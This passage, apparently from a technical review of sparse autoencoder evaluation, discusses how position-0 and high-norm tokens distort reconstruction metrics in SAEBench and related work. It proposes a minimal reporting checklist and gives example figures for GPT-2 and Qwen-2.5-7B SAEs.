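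A few bands of positions would be enough to detect such changes. In one experiment, Delisle and Tan grouped positions as 0, 1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on, doubling the width up to a final band for positions 64 onwards. Extending this scheme to 2,048 tokens would require only 12 numbers, and the wide later bands would contain enough tokens to limit noise.

They used the bands in the earlier importance test that swaps a feature's active values instead of setting them to zero. In Pythia-160M, 50.5 per cent of the top 50 features recurred in another training run when the new values could come from any position, and 75 per cent recurred when the values had to come from the same band. The strength of important features evidently depends on position, but much of this may be due to position 0, because it had a band to itself.

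### What benchmarks and releases report

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined eight tests of SAEs into a standard benchmark and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. They leave BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens out of every test because some published SAEs were not trained on them. They computed the core scores on texts of 128 tokens but trained their own SAEs on texts of 1,024 tokens, so these scores cover only the first eighth of the training positions.

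The exclusion rule has different effects in the two models they trained SAEs on. In Gemma-2-2B, excluding special tokens removes most of the problem. PC1 then holds about 15 per cent of the variance, and total FVU understates content error by a factor of only about 1.2. Pythia-160M has no BOS token by default, so unless the evaluation adds one, the rule removes no high-norm tokens at position 0. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds 87 per cent of the variance at the layer the benchmark uses, which implies that total FVU understates content error by a factor of about 8.

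For one test on computer code, Karvonen and colleagues drop the first 150 characters of each file to avoid licence notices. This doesn't remove the first position, because the next remaining token takes its place.

Later work has adopted these conventions. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses the same exclusions and 128-token texts, and reports mean squared error and explained variance. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also reports both, because squared error varies with the size of the activations at different layers. Both papers report each metric as a single average over tokens.

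*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits the benchmark's measures of feature quality. According to Delisle and Tan, it finds that several are noisy or do not reflect whether an SAE has recovered the true features. But it mostly keeps the default settings, so it does not test how the choice of tokens affects the scores.

SAE releases have no such common standard and differ in their exclusion and scaling rules. Lieberum and colleagues are unusual in publishing scores by position.

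### A proposal for a minimal report

These arguments suggest a short list of what to publish with an SAE. It is a proposal, not an existing standard.

1. The average and maximum text length, in training and in testing.
2. Whether position 0 holds a BOS token or ordinary text.
3. Which tokens the researchers excluded, stated separately for training, scoring and splicing.
4. The norm cutoff, the share of tokens above it, and PC1's share of the variance with and without those tokens.
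5. The reconstruction error outside PC1 for high-norm and ordinary tokens, along with the total error.
6. The damage from splicing for the same two groups.

Both errors in the fifth item should be divided by the content variance of ordinary tokens. This avoids the undefined ratio at a BOS token and makes the two groups directly comparable. Delisle and Tan's results already supply most of the entries for two models.

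| Item | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | about 70 on average, at most 128 | about 70 on average, at most 128 |
| Token at position 0 | ordinary text | ordinary text |
| Excluded tokens | padding | padding |
| Norm cutoff | 752 | 2,848 |
| Share of tokens above the cutoff | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| PC1's share of variance, all tokens | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Total FVU, all tokens | 0.0044 | 0.0004 |
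| Error outside PC1, ordinary tokens | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Error outside PC1, high-norm tokens | 0.06 | 5.0 |
| Loss added by splicing at all tokens | 0.081 nats | 0.115 nats |

Total FVU does not show how much the two SAEs differ in their error outside PC1. At high-norm tokens, the GPT-2 SAE's error is less than half its error at ordinary tokens. The Qwen SAE's error at high-norm tokens is five times the entire content variance of an ordinary token, even though its total FVU is 11 times lower than the GPT-2 SAE's.

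The last row does not yet separate the two groups. To separate them, a researcher would splice only the high-norm tokens in one run and only the ordinary tokens in another. In each run, the researcher would average the rise in loss separately over predictions made at high-norm tokens and at ordinary ones, so that text length doesn't dilute the result.

| | Loss at high-norm tokens | Loss at ordinary tokens |
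|---|---|---|
| Splice high-norm tokens only | mainly the cancellation route | the attention route |
| Splice ordinary tokens only | errors carried from earlier ordinary tokens | the usual cost of the SAE |

In GPT-2, the first token is normally the only one with a high norm, so the lower left entry would be zero. The top row would show how much of the damage that Gao and colleagues measured stays at the first position and how much spreads to later tokens.

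The extra computing time is small. On a single consumer graphics card, the full benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues takes 110 minutes for an SAE with 16,000 features, and the core tests take 9 of those minutes. Even if each of the two additional runs took as long as all the core tests, together they would add 18 minutes. Scores for the 12 position bands would need no further runs. These scores would be most useful when people apply an SAE to texts longer than those it was trained on.
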